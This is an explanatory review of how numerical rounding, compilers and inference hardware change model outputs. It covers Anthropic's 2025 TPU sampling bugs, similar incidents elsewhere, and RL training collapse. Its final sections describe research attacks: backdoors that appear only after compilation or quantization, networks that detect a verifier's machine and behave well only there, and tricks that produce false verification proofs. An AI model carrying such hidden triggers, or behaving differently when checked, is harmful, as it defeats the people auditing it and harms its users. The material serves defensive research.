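The ranking takes time because Anthropic splits its models over tens of chips or more, which have to exchange data to sort the tokens. Servers can save work with a top-k operation, which finds only the k highest-scoring tokens. An approximate top-k operation is faster still but may miss some of them. A common design divides the vocabulary into groups and keeps only the highest-scoring token from each. A token drops out if a higher-scoring one is in its group, so lower-ranked tokens are more likely to be lost, and the top token should always survive.

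### The workaround of December 2024

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Engineers added a workaround for that case but did not find the cause until August 2025.

The cause was a mix of number formats. Claude computes its next-token probabilities in bf16, but the part of a TPU that handles these operations natively uses fp32. XLA can therefore speed up a program by running some of its bf16 operations in fp32, which the compiler setting `xla_allow_excess_precision` permits by default. The extra precision is harmless if every operation uses it, but XLA changes only some operations.

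For example, token A might have a score of 5.001 and token B a score of 5.010. In fp32, B ranks first. In bf16, the next number above 5 is 5.03125, so both scores round to 5.0. The scores are then tied, and an operation in bf16 may select A, perhaps only because A comes earlier in the vocabulary.

Choosing A would do little harm, because B is only about 0.9% more likely at a temperature of 1. Rounding can do more harm when one step relies on another step's result. Suppose one step finds the highest score in fp32, 5.010, and the next step keeps only tokens whose bf16 score is at least that high. Both tokens have a bf16 score of 5.0, so the program discards both. This simplified example shows how a disagreement over rounding can remove the best token from consideration.

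Anthropic's engineers concluded that the compiler was working as designed in this case. They rewrote the token-selection code to avoid the mismatch and to better handle tokens near the top-p threshold. They also removed the December workaround, believing it was no longer needed.

### The bug behind the workaround

The workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the approximate top-k operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and could omit the most probable token. Anthropic had accepted the approximation because it expected errors only among the least probable tokens.

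In the top-p example above, losing the first token would remove 70% of the probability. The server would rescale the remaining probabilities to total 100%, so the second token's chance would rise from 20% to about 67%, and the fourth's from 2.5% to about 8%. The resulting sentence might still be readable but contain a poorly chosen word or a wrong digit.

The bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the top-k step, and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. Compilers often merge neighbouring operations, so an extra debugging step can change the machine code around it. Batch size also varies with traffic, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the bug on TPUs but gave correct results on CPUs, and sent it to the XLA developers.

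Anthropic confirmed the bug only in Haiku 3.5, but believes it may also have affected some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code from that model as a precaution.

### Why the checks missed it

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also tested the system by hand and released changes to a small group of users first. These checks did not detect the decline users reported. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes a wrong token in the middle of a calculation may correct the error and reach the right answer, so a benchmark that grades only the final answer records no fault. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, a problem that grows when a fault affects under 1% of requests.

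Users noticed the decline, but their reports were hard to interpret. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random variation. Chatbot users often complain about declining quality, and Willison notes that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, said the service had also had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

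Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search further. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The rules kept engineers from seeing many of the faulty answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a more basic criticism from Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. Hearn pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small part of a program after each change. The test program for the compiler bug only printed its results for a person to read, and Anthropic's planned improvements were mainly more evaluations of the whole model.

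Hearn has a point, because it is easy to test the most important requirement, that the approximate list includes the token with the highest score. Nobody has to judge whether an answer is good. But the test might still have passed, because the bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and neighbouring operations. To catch it, engineers would have to run the test on TPUs, inside the same compiled program that serves customers, and with many batch sizes.

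### The fixes

Anthropic switched from approximate to exact top-k, accepting a small loss of efficiency. During the investigation, its engineers had found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it had been. They also moved some other operations to fp32 so that different steps would use the same precision. Exact top-k can include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, so Anthropic said a few customers might benefit from adjusting their settings.

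These changes avoid the faulty operation but do not fix the compiler. Anthropic was still working with the XLA team on a fix when it published its account, so other TPU programs that used approximate top-k could still have triggered the bug.

Anthropic also added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use, which could catch routing faults that never appear on a test server. The company planned better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep reporting specific changes in behaviour.

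Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, questioned whether using three hardware platforms justified slower development and a worse customer experience. Two of the three faults occurred only on TPU servers, but relying on a single platform would not necessarily have helped if that platform had been the TPU. Using several platforms also makes differential testing possible.

### What Anthropic did not report

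Anthropic reports the share of requests affected by the routing fault, but not the share affected by the corrupted output or the compiler bug. It also does not say how far any benchmark score fell, or why servers built for long prompts gave worse answers to short ones.

Anthropic's account also doesn't report any measurement of the effect on safety behaviour, such as how often Claude refused dangerous requests. Losing the most probable token could matter a great deal, because the first few words of an answer often determine whether the model refuses. If a model gives a 95% probability to a word that begins a refusal, and the server drops that word, the model has to start its answer with an alternative. Some alternatives may also lead to a refusal, and the model may correct itself later. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the faults led to harmful answers, but the effect is unknown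 without a measurement.

### Reports from other providers

OpenAI had a similar failure on 20 February 2024, but it was much easier to notice than the compiler bug in Claude because ChatGPT began producing word sequences that made no sense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug into the step that chooses tokens, and kernels gave wrong results on certain GPU configurations.

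Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, grew after OpenAI released a new model in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation that found several small problems but no single large cause. The clearest fault was again in token selection. Codex uses constrained sampling, which allows only tokens that fit a required format. A bug in this code produced token sequences unlike those the model had been trained on, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. OpenAI estimated that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

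The team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines. A statistical model of which users kept using Codex gave some support to this finding, and OpenAI removed the machines. An improved feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. To reduce the number of possible causes, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and planned to remove another 80.

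A 2026 case involved the server's cache of intermediate results. Users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during long programming tasks. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's report, engineers could not reproduce the problem in a standard setup. When they imitated the live service and raised the load, only 3 to 5 requests in 10,000 failed.

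Zhipu AI splits each request between two groups of GPUs. One reads the prompt and fills the cache, and the other uses the cache to write the answer. When a request ended early, the writing group could free its cache memory for a new request before the reading group had finished sending the old data. The old data could then overwrite part of the new request's cache. A second timing bug let the model start calculating before its cached data had finished loading. Zhipu AI fixed both by making each side wait for a signal that the data transfer was complete.

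Zhipu AI also found a way to detect such failures as they happen. Its servers use speculative decoding, in which a fast method proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Garbled answers had unusually few accepted tokens, and repetitive answers had unusually many. The server now stops an answer longer than 128 tokens if the accepted length falls below 1.4. It also stops any answer if the acceptance rate exceeds 0.96. The check doesn't need a known correct answer, so it works on live traffic.

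A crash can leave a core dump, which is a copy of the program's memory at the moment it crashes. None of the faults in Claude left such a record, so engineers had less evidence than they would have had from a crash. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI analysed many crashes together to find an 18-year-old bug in the data infrastructure that its models use to look up information.

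Claude Code's quality declined again in spring 2026, this time from causes outside the stack. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes the decline to a lower default reasoning effort, a caching change that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be less wordy. Customers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected. Stella Laurenzo, a user who published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, found that the model had begun doing less research before editing files.

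Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations seven months earlier, but its tests for Claude Code were still too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality caused by the new instruction, according to InfoQ (2026). The caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and Anthropic's staff were using different builds of the program from its customers. OpenAI had moved all its employees to the public setup during the Codex investigation, and after the 2026 incident Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public version too.

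## One model run on different accelerators and servers

Anthropic has to check every change to Claude on three families of chips, because code that works on one may fail on another. Wen and colleagues measured how often outputs differ between chips by running 100,000 synthetic models on accelerators from five vendors. A model's answers can also differ between two NVIDIA GPUs, or change on a single server as its traffic changes. Such differences can ruin a model during training.

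### Five vendors' chips

Wen and colleagues collected about 170,000 PyTorch models from two public libraries. Many differed only in their weights, so removing duplicates left 3,711 distinct architectures. They added 300 code repositories from published research and recorded the operators that each model used. A program then joined random pieces of these models into new models of about 1,000 operators each. Where two pieces did not fit, it trimmed or padded the data between them. It also swapped some operators for similar ones.

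Every chip received the same random inputs. Two outputs agreed if each pair of numbers, a from one chip and b from the other, met this condition:

|a − b| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |b|

The fixed 0.0005 keeps trivial differences between values near zero from counting as errors, and 0.0001 × |b| allows larger numbers to differ by more. For example, a may differ from b by 0.0006 if b is 1, and by about 0.1 if b is 1,000. The whole model counted as inconsistent if one pair was outside the limit.

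The agreement rates below cover the 87,840 models that ran on all five chips. The last column covers 77,291 models whose outputs agreed on every chip, which Wen and colleagues then tried to compile.

| Chip | Operators with hardware support | Outputs matching NVIDIA's | Models that failed to compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 488 | (baseline) | 29 |
| AMD MI300X | 488 | 99.8% | 28 |
| Intel Max 1100 | 449 | 99.6% | 87 |
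| Huawei Ascend 910B | 407 | 95% | about 1,500 |
| Apple M4 Pro | 332 | 86% | 1,722 |

Apple's chip lacks hardware support for about a third of NVIDIA's operators, and Huawei's for about a sixth. The gaps include fast attention kernels, multiplication with weights stored in 4 bits, and a fast version of Adam, a standard training algorithm. More than 10% of the models failed on these two platforms with errors about unsupported operations. Some operators moved to the CPU without warning, which slows a model down, and some on Huawei's chip silently converted 64-bit numbers to a less precise format.

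The compilation failures in the table come from TorchDynamo, a newer part of PyTorch that passes a model to each vendor's own compiler. Unsupported operations caused nearly all the failures on Apple's and Huawei's chips. The count for Intel is uncertain because, according to the study's text, unsupported operations alone caused 172 failures there. PyTorch's older compiler failed on at most 39 models on any chip. Some of those failures were endless loops in which one step simplified a branch in the program and a later step undid the change.

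### Why the chips disagreed

Wen and colleagues traced a sample of inconsistent models to the first operator in each whose outputs differed. They found 13 faulty operators on Huawei's platform and 11 on Apple's. Apple's version of `aten::pad`, which adds elements around the edge of a tensor, overwrote existing data when the padding was very large (above 65,536 elements in one dimension, for example). Most of Huawei's faulty operators belong to the backward pass, so they are a greater risk to training than to everyday use.

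The chips also treated NaN and infinity differently. Apple's `aten::reshape`, which should only rearrange numbers, sometimes turned NaN into zero. On AMD's chip, a normalisation operator appeared to replace NaN with values interpolated from nearby data. Both behaviours hide the NaN values that developers rely on to detect broken calculations.

Other disagreements had no correct answer to compare with. When a program divided a positive integer by zero, NVIDIA's chip returned 4,294,967,295, Apple's returned 0, and AMD's returned the original number plus one. Timing also affected some results. When several values had to go to the same position, the operator `aten::max_unpool2d` gave three different results in 10,000 identical runs on AMD's chip, but the same result every time on NVIDIA's.

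The researchers' itemised list contains 32 platform-specific problems, although their abstract gives 40. They also found seven faults in PyTorch itself.

These agreement rates don't show how often a real model would change its answer on another chip. The synthetic models performed no useful task, and their random combinations of operators probably produce NaN, infinity and other extreme values more often than trained networks do. The 86% for Apple may therefore exaggerate the problem for ordinary models. But a difference small enough to pass the test could still change a language model's next word if two candidates were nearly tied. A result that matched NVIDIA's could also be wrong, since NVIDIA's chip was only the baseline. Each model ran on a single device, so the experiment could not detect faults in the communication between chips that large models depend on.

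### Why a server's answers depend on its traffic

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the answer should be the same every time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and got 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

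The variation comes from batch size, which depends on how many people are using the server. With a large batch, a GPU can keep all its cores busy by giving each one complete sums to calculate. With a small batch, there are too few sums to occupy every core, so a fast kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.

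If exactly the same batch of requests arrived again, the server would produce the same output. But users can't see or control the other requests in their batch, so the answers seem to vary at random. Thinking Machines notes that servers running on CPUs or TPUs have the same problem.

The company wrote replacement kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. For matrix multiplication, it used one fixed configuration instead of choosing the fastest for each size. For attention, it had the kernel divide a sequence into pieces of a fixed length rather than a fixed number of pieces. For example, a sequence of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

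The replacement kernels made answers repeatable but slowed the server. On one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with vLLM's usual kernels and 55 seconds with the first version of the replacements. An improved attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the usual kernels. Thinking Machines had done little to optimise the code, and other developers soon built on it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the SGLang server that uses the same method. Answers are repeatable with these kernels only if the GPU type and software version stay the same.

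### Reasoning models on different GPUs

The 12 hardware settings that Yuan and colleagues compared affected the length of answers as well as their accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose AIME score had a standard deviation of 9 points in bf16, the length of the answer to a typical AIME problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. On MATH500, the text of more than 90% of the model's answers differed between settings in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32. Token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones.

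Evaluators can reduce the effect on scores by averaging many randomly sampled answers instead of using one answer at temperature zero. The same model's average score in bf16 had a standard deviation across settings of 1.7 points with 16 answers per AIME problem and 0.4 points with 64. These figures cover only six settings, so they are not strictly comparable with the 9 points. At 64 answers, the standard deviation in fp32 was about twice that in bf16, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to statistical noise in such a small set of problems.

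*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong et al., 2026) compared three models on four benchmarks at temperature zero, using three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. In bf16, the output text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. Repeated runs on the same GPU also differed in up to 25% of comparisons, because the batches varied. Different texts often reach the same final answer, so these percentages do not measure changes in accuracy.

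A model's outputs differ between GPU generations partly because NVIDIA's libraries use different kernels for each one. The GPUs' tensor cores, the units that multiply small blocks of numbers, also round in undocumented ways that differ between generations.

Cooper and colleagues explain how often a change of hardware changes a token. The server picks a different token only if the new hardware shifts the gap between the top two scores by more than the gap itself. Switching GPUs in bf16 typically shifted the gap by about 0.06. For roughly 1% of tokens the gap was below 0.1, so the top token was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens would encounter about 100 such near-ties, and the text could diverge at each one. The number of tokens with a gap below a small threshold is roughly proportional to that threshold, so ten times more precision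 leads to about a tenth as many changed tokens, but never guarantees zero.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores weights in bf16 and converts them to fp32 just before each multiplication. It needs 34% less memory than running entirely in fp32. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, LayerCast left differences in at most 0.51% of problems. Their own system, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of additions for each size of matrix and avoids the tensor cores. With ReproFuse, one problem still differed in one of the 12 combinations, because of an attention kernel that ReproFuse does not replace. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

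One apparent hardware effect in these tests came from the date in the prompt. Llama 3.2's prompt template includes the current date, so runs on either side of midnight gave the model different prompts. This alone caused results to differ between GPUs on up to 37.6% of problems, until the researchers used the same date in every run.

### Hidden settings in inference servers

When people change their inference software, differences in settings can affect results more than rounding does. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models with five inference servers and a reference library, Hugging Face's transformers. Their main tests all used the same type of GPU, a batch size of one and a temperature of zero. The largest gap in these tests was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with the reference library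 and 61.9% with the Ollama server.

Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of that gap. Ollama added an extra start token to the prompt, even though the researchers had requested an unchanged prompt. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised repeated tokens, which can damage step-by-step reasoning because calculations often have to repeat numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so their effects probably overlap.

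Smaller differences remained after such corrections. Several servers save time by storing and reusing intermediate results for the start of a prompt, which can change the order of additions. Switching this off raised the same model's GPQA-Diamond score by 3.5 points, or seven questions, on the Ollama server, but lowered it by one question on the llama.cpp server. No single optimisation consistently made models better or worse.

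The same DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to bypass its safeguards also varied by 8.9 percentage points between servers. A safety result from one server may therefore not hold on another, but readers often can't tell which server a study used. Among 2,257 papers that ran open models locally and offered no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the inference software.

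### When training software and inference software disagree

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and a training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast inference server such as vLLM and calculate the adjustments with separate training software. Both programs load the same weights, but their kernels differ, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Researchers call this the training-inference mismatch.

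*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, whose answer to a mathematics problem contained the words "The problem states that there exist real numbers". After "The problem states", vLLM gave the highest probability to "that". The training software, with the same weights and the same preceding words, gave the highest probability to a colon and a new line.

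 The study found that the two programs agreed closely on most tokens and sharply disagreed on a few.

The mismatch matters because the training calculation assumes that the answers came from the model it is adjusting. For each token, the disagreement is the ratio

k = p_training / p_inference

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If every token had a ratio of 1.001, an answer of 5,000 tokens would have a ratio of about 148. In practice, ratios above and below 1 partly cancel, but the ratio for a long answer still tends to be further from 1 than the ratio for a short one.

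To measure the damage, the researchers built VeXact, an inference program that uses the same kernels and order of additions as the training software and so gives identical probabilities. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. The vLLM run improved until about step 280, after which its average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

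Training a smaller model with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also failed with vLLM. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one. The reward eventually collapsed to nearly zero when the training software recalculated the old probabilities, and fell to about 0.4 when it used vLLM's instead. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. Using vLLM's old probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the training software still calculates the adjustments from its own version of the model. In a separate check of the first ten training steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the intended direction, compared with none when using VeXact.

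Thinking Machines saw a similar collapse in its experiment, but training ran smoothly once the two programs gave identical results. These experiments all used mathematics problems, so the size of the effect on other tasks is less certain.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to bf16's coarse rounding. They trained a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should eventually approach 100% accuracy. Standard GRPO in bf16 peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another before it collapsed. With both training and inference in fp16, whose steps between numbers are eight times finer, accuracy reached about 99%, and the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller. Running only the inference server in fp32 also prevented the collapse,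 but made inference nearly three times slower.

The programs produce different outputs because they perform operations differently and each operation rounds its result. VeXact removes the differences between the operations, while fp16 makes the rounding errors smaller. Switching to fp16 is much easier, but its narrow range could cause overflows in very large models.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, for each token, are especially vulnerable because a tiny rounding difference can make the two programs select different experts. The results then differ by far more than rounding alone would explain. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that rounding accounts for most of the small disagreements in such a model, while different choices of experts greatly increase the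 extreme ones.

Many developers leave the mismatch in place and correct for it by multiplying each token's contribution to training by k. A few enormous ratios can then dominate an update, so they usually cap k at a fixed value. A fixed cap mainly affects tokens that the model considered unlikely, because the same underlying disagreement changes their ratios more. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap that depends on the training software's probability p for the token:

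cap = 1 + λ(1 − p)

If the setting λ is 1, the cap is 1.9 for a token with a probability of 10% and 1.1 for one with a probability of 90%. This method had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models tested.

Such corrections can stabilise training, but they still optimise the weights for the training software rather than for the inference server that users rely on. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap. In their tests, only one correction kept GRPO stable in bf16. The model trained with it scored 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% for training in fp16. Part of that difference may arise because the model learns more slowly with the correction, rather than from the deployment gap.

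## Models that pass a check and change once compiled or deployed

Formal verification is the strictest check available for a neural network. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the network has some property for every input in a given range, whereas a tester can only try inputs one at a time.

The property that researchers study most is robustness, because tiny changes to an image can make a network change its decision. Given an input x and a distance ε, the verifier tries to prove that

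class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

For an image of a handwritten digit with pixel brightness from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 can mean that all pixels may change at the same time, each by up to 0.1. In every such case, a complete verifier can in principle either prove that the model's decision stays the same or find an altered image that changes it. An incomplete verifier is faster but sometimes inconclusive.

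Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, with no rounding. The deployed program rounds after nearly every operation, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the kernel and the batch size. One network can therefore become many slightly different programs, and a proof about the real-number function need not hold for any of them. Many verifiers also use floating point themselves, so rounding can affect the proof too.

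### A sum that changes sign

Suppose the last step of a network adds 16,777,216, 1 and 1, then subtracts 16,777,216 and another 1. The system approves a request if the result is positive. In exact arithmetic the result is 1. In fp32, the numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so adding a single 1 has no effect, and the order of the additions decides the outcome:

((1 + 1) + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 1 = 1

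((16,777,216 + 1) + 1) − 16,777,216 − 1 = −1

Some verifiers guard against rounding errors by calculating with intervals. They keep a lower and an upper limit for each number, and round the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact answer always lies within the limits. But a verifier that adds in the first order never has to round, so its interval for the result is exactly 1 to 1. It proves that the system approves the request, even though the system rejects it when run on a machine that adds in the second order. If the verifier added in the second order, its interval would be −1 to 3, and it would correctly give no proof.

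*On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) gives a 64-bit version of this sum. Limits that contain the exact answer may not contain the answer a particular machine computes.

### False proofs

MIPVerify is a complete verifier that translates a network into equations and inequalities for a commercial solver. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for images on which its proofs were false. They trained one small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove that the network was robust on it, then searched for a nearby image that the network classified differently when run.

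Jia and Rinard tried this on five of PyTorch's methods for computing a convolution on CPUs and GPUs. Of 320 combinations of picture and method, 82 gave a false proof. The Winograd method, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them. Because they had deliberately made the pictures borderline, these figures don't show how often a proof about an ordinary picture is false.

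It was harder to get a false proof from CROWN, an incomplete verifier, because its estimates are somewhat conservative. It could not prove robustness for any of the darkened digits, so it gave no false proofs for them. Jia and Rinard still got a false proof from it when they designed the network as well as the input.

An attacker who designs the network can do far more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) added a hidden switch to a digit classifier. One neuron in the switch adds a huge positive number, an equally huge negative number and 1. When the network runs, the huge numbers cancel first and leave 1, but MIPVerify's solvers lost the 1 to rounding and treated the neuron as permanently off. Brightening the top left pixel by slightly more than 0.05 activated the switch and moved every prediction to the next digit, so a 3 became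 a 4.

With an ε of 0.1, MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were misclassified or could be made so, the same as for the original network, but the true figure was 100%. Anyone who inspected the weights would notice such huge numbers, so Zombori and colleagues also spread them over 20 or 50 layers as products of ordinary-looking weights. The verifier was still wrong in nearly every trial.

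Zombori and colleagues also found a defence that takes little computation: changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The huge numbers then no longer cancel exactly. In about half of cases the switch stays off permanently, and in the other half the verifier can detect it. In one network whose switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the problem on 98.3% of the test images. The network's accuracy did not change. The researchers expected other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

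At the 2025 ICML conference, researchers from the same group at the University of Szeged presented backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker can switch on) that detect where a network is running. For example, the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A similar sum can reveal the order of additions, which may differ between a CPU and a GPU. The network can then behave well on the verifier's machine and badly in production. Szász attributes the weakness to bound propagation, which passes limits from layer to layer, because its results depend on numerical precision and the order of operations.

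### Does the slack in a proof absorb the rounding?

One might hope that a sufficiently cautious proof would cover rounding errors anyway. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a simpler kind of proof. The verifier first calculates a number L that limits how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change as the input changes. An input passes if

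m > L × ε

where m is the gap between the winning class and a rival. If m is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 1.5, so the decision holds. L is usually much larger than it needs to be, which leaves slack.

Murray examined a verifier that calculates in exact fractions and whose code has been formally proved correct. On three ordinary image classifiers, he found false proofs only for changes of about two millionths or less, and none among the test images at the distances researchers normally use. For honestly trained fp32 networks of this kind, ignoring rounding seems to do little harm in practice.

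Murray then altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic. This hardly changed the networks as the verifier analyzes them, but it made their rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the verifier still passed 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray found false proofs for 24 of those images. On the altered CIFAR-10 network, he found false proofs for 370 images, or 7.9% of those that passed. His search could miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

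### Backdoors that appear on compilation

These attacks target verifiers, which few developers of large models use. Most people who download a model test it on ordinary inputs, and some also scan it for backdoors. An image classifier with a backdoor might work normally until a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the corner of a picture. Scanners usually examine the model before compilation.

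Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, created models in which the trigger has no effect at that stage and starts to work after compilation. The compiler is the official version and, unlike the one behind Claude's problems in 2025, needs no bug. It only has to rearrange arithmetic, for example by replacing

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2

The two formulas are mathematically equal, but rounding can make their results differ. Chen and colleagues found that compilation changed the outputs of ordinary models by less than a millionth. Their attack magnifies such a difference with an activation function, which can output zero for any value below a threshold. If the threshold lies between the compiled and uncompiled values, the neuron is on in one version of the model and off in the other. The attacker arranges for this to happen only when the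 trigger is present, and trains the rest of the network to respond to that neuron.

The attacker must train a model and publish it where the victim will download it, but needs no access to the victim's computer. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows which compiler the victim uses. Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime, on a CPU and a GPU. After compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 96.6% to 100% of the time. Before compilation, it did so about as often as expected by chance, and four backdoor detectors gave the models similar scores to clean ones.

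The attack also worked with NVIDIA's TensorRT compiler, and on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which are tiny by current standards. Some backdoors, but not all, worked with compilers that the attacker had not prepared for. An attacker can also target a single setup. In one model, the trigger worked 99.79% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but only at the level of chance on the other five setups, so a tester using a different compiler would have missed the backdoor.

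Chen and colleagues also searched for triggers in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which nobody had tampered with, and reported finding them in 31. They first adjusted an image until the model's top two classes were almost tied, so that rounding could change the decision. They then replaced as many pixels as possible with random values while the decision still flipped at least 80% of the time. The remaining triggers were large. The experiment shows that compilation can change a popular model's decision on specially made inputs, but unlike in the deliberate attack, an attacker could not make the model give any answer they chose.

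An older attack corrupts the compiler. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who controls the compiler or the part of it that handles one kind of chip. The attacker might distribute compiled models, offer a ready-made compiler, or contribute code for new hardware to an open-source project. The compiler inserts a backdoor into the compiled program, while the published weights and training data remain clean.

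ImpNet's trigger is a pattern of repetition. In one example, a text classifier stops reporting a violent passage as harmful when the word "and" occurs at certain intervals. The text trigger does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The image trigger has 300 bits of entropy, so a random guess has a 1 in 2³⁰⁰ chance of succeeding. The triggers always worked, and the backdoor did not affect clean inputs. Retraining the original model does not help, because the same compiler will add the backdoor again.

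### Quantization can do the same

Many users quantize large language models, storing each weight in fewer bits so the model fits in memory. If a format can store only multiples of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore become the same quantized model, and some of them may behave well even if the quantized model does not.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, were the first to exploit this in language models. Their attack produces a model that appears harmless at full precision, but whose weights all round to those of a harmful model when quantized. An attacker could publish the full-precision version on Hugging Face and wait for users to quantize it. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) also assumes that the attacker has no control over the model after uploading it. Its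 attack targets three common formats, 8-bit INT8 and 4-bit FP4 and NF4.

The first attacks worked only on simple rounding. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap: A Practical Attack on GGUF Quantization*, attacked the more complicated GGUF formats, which the Ollama and llama.cpp servers use, and broke nine of them on three language models. They report a difference of 88.7% for writing insecure code, 85.0% for inserting content of the attacker's choice, and 30.1% for refusing harmless requests.

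These attacks are in one respect more practical than the compiler backdoors, because quantization changes weights by far more than compilation changes outputs, so the attacker doesn't have to magnify tiny rounding differences.

### Proofs about the program that runs

The most direct way to avoid false proofs is to verify the actual code, including its number formats and order of operations. Engineers already use software verifiers to look for bugs in industrial programs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. One task used the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), which should never fall as x rises. In fp32, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

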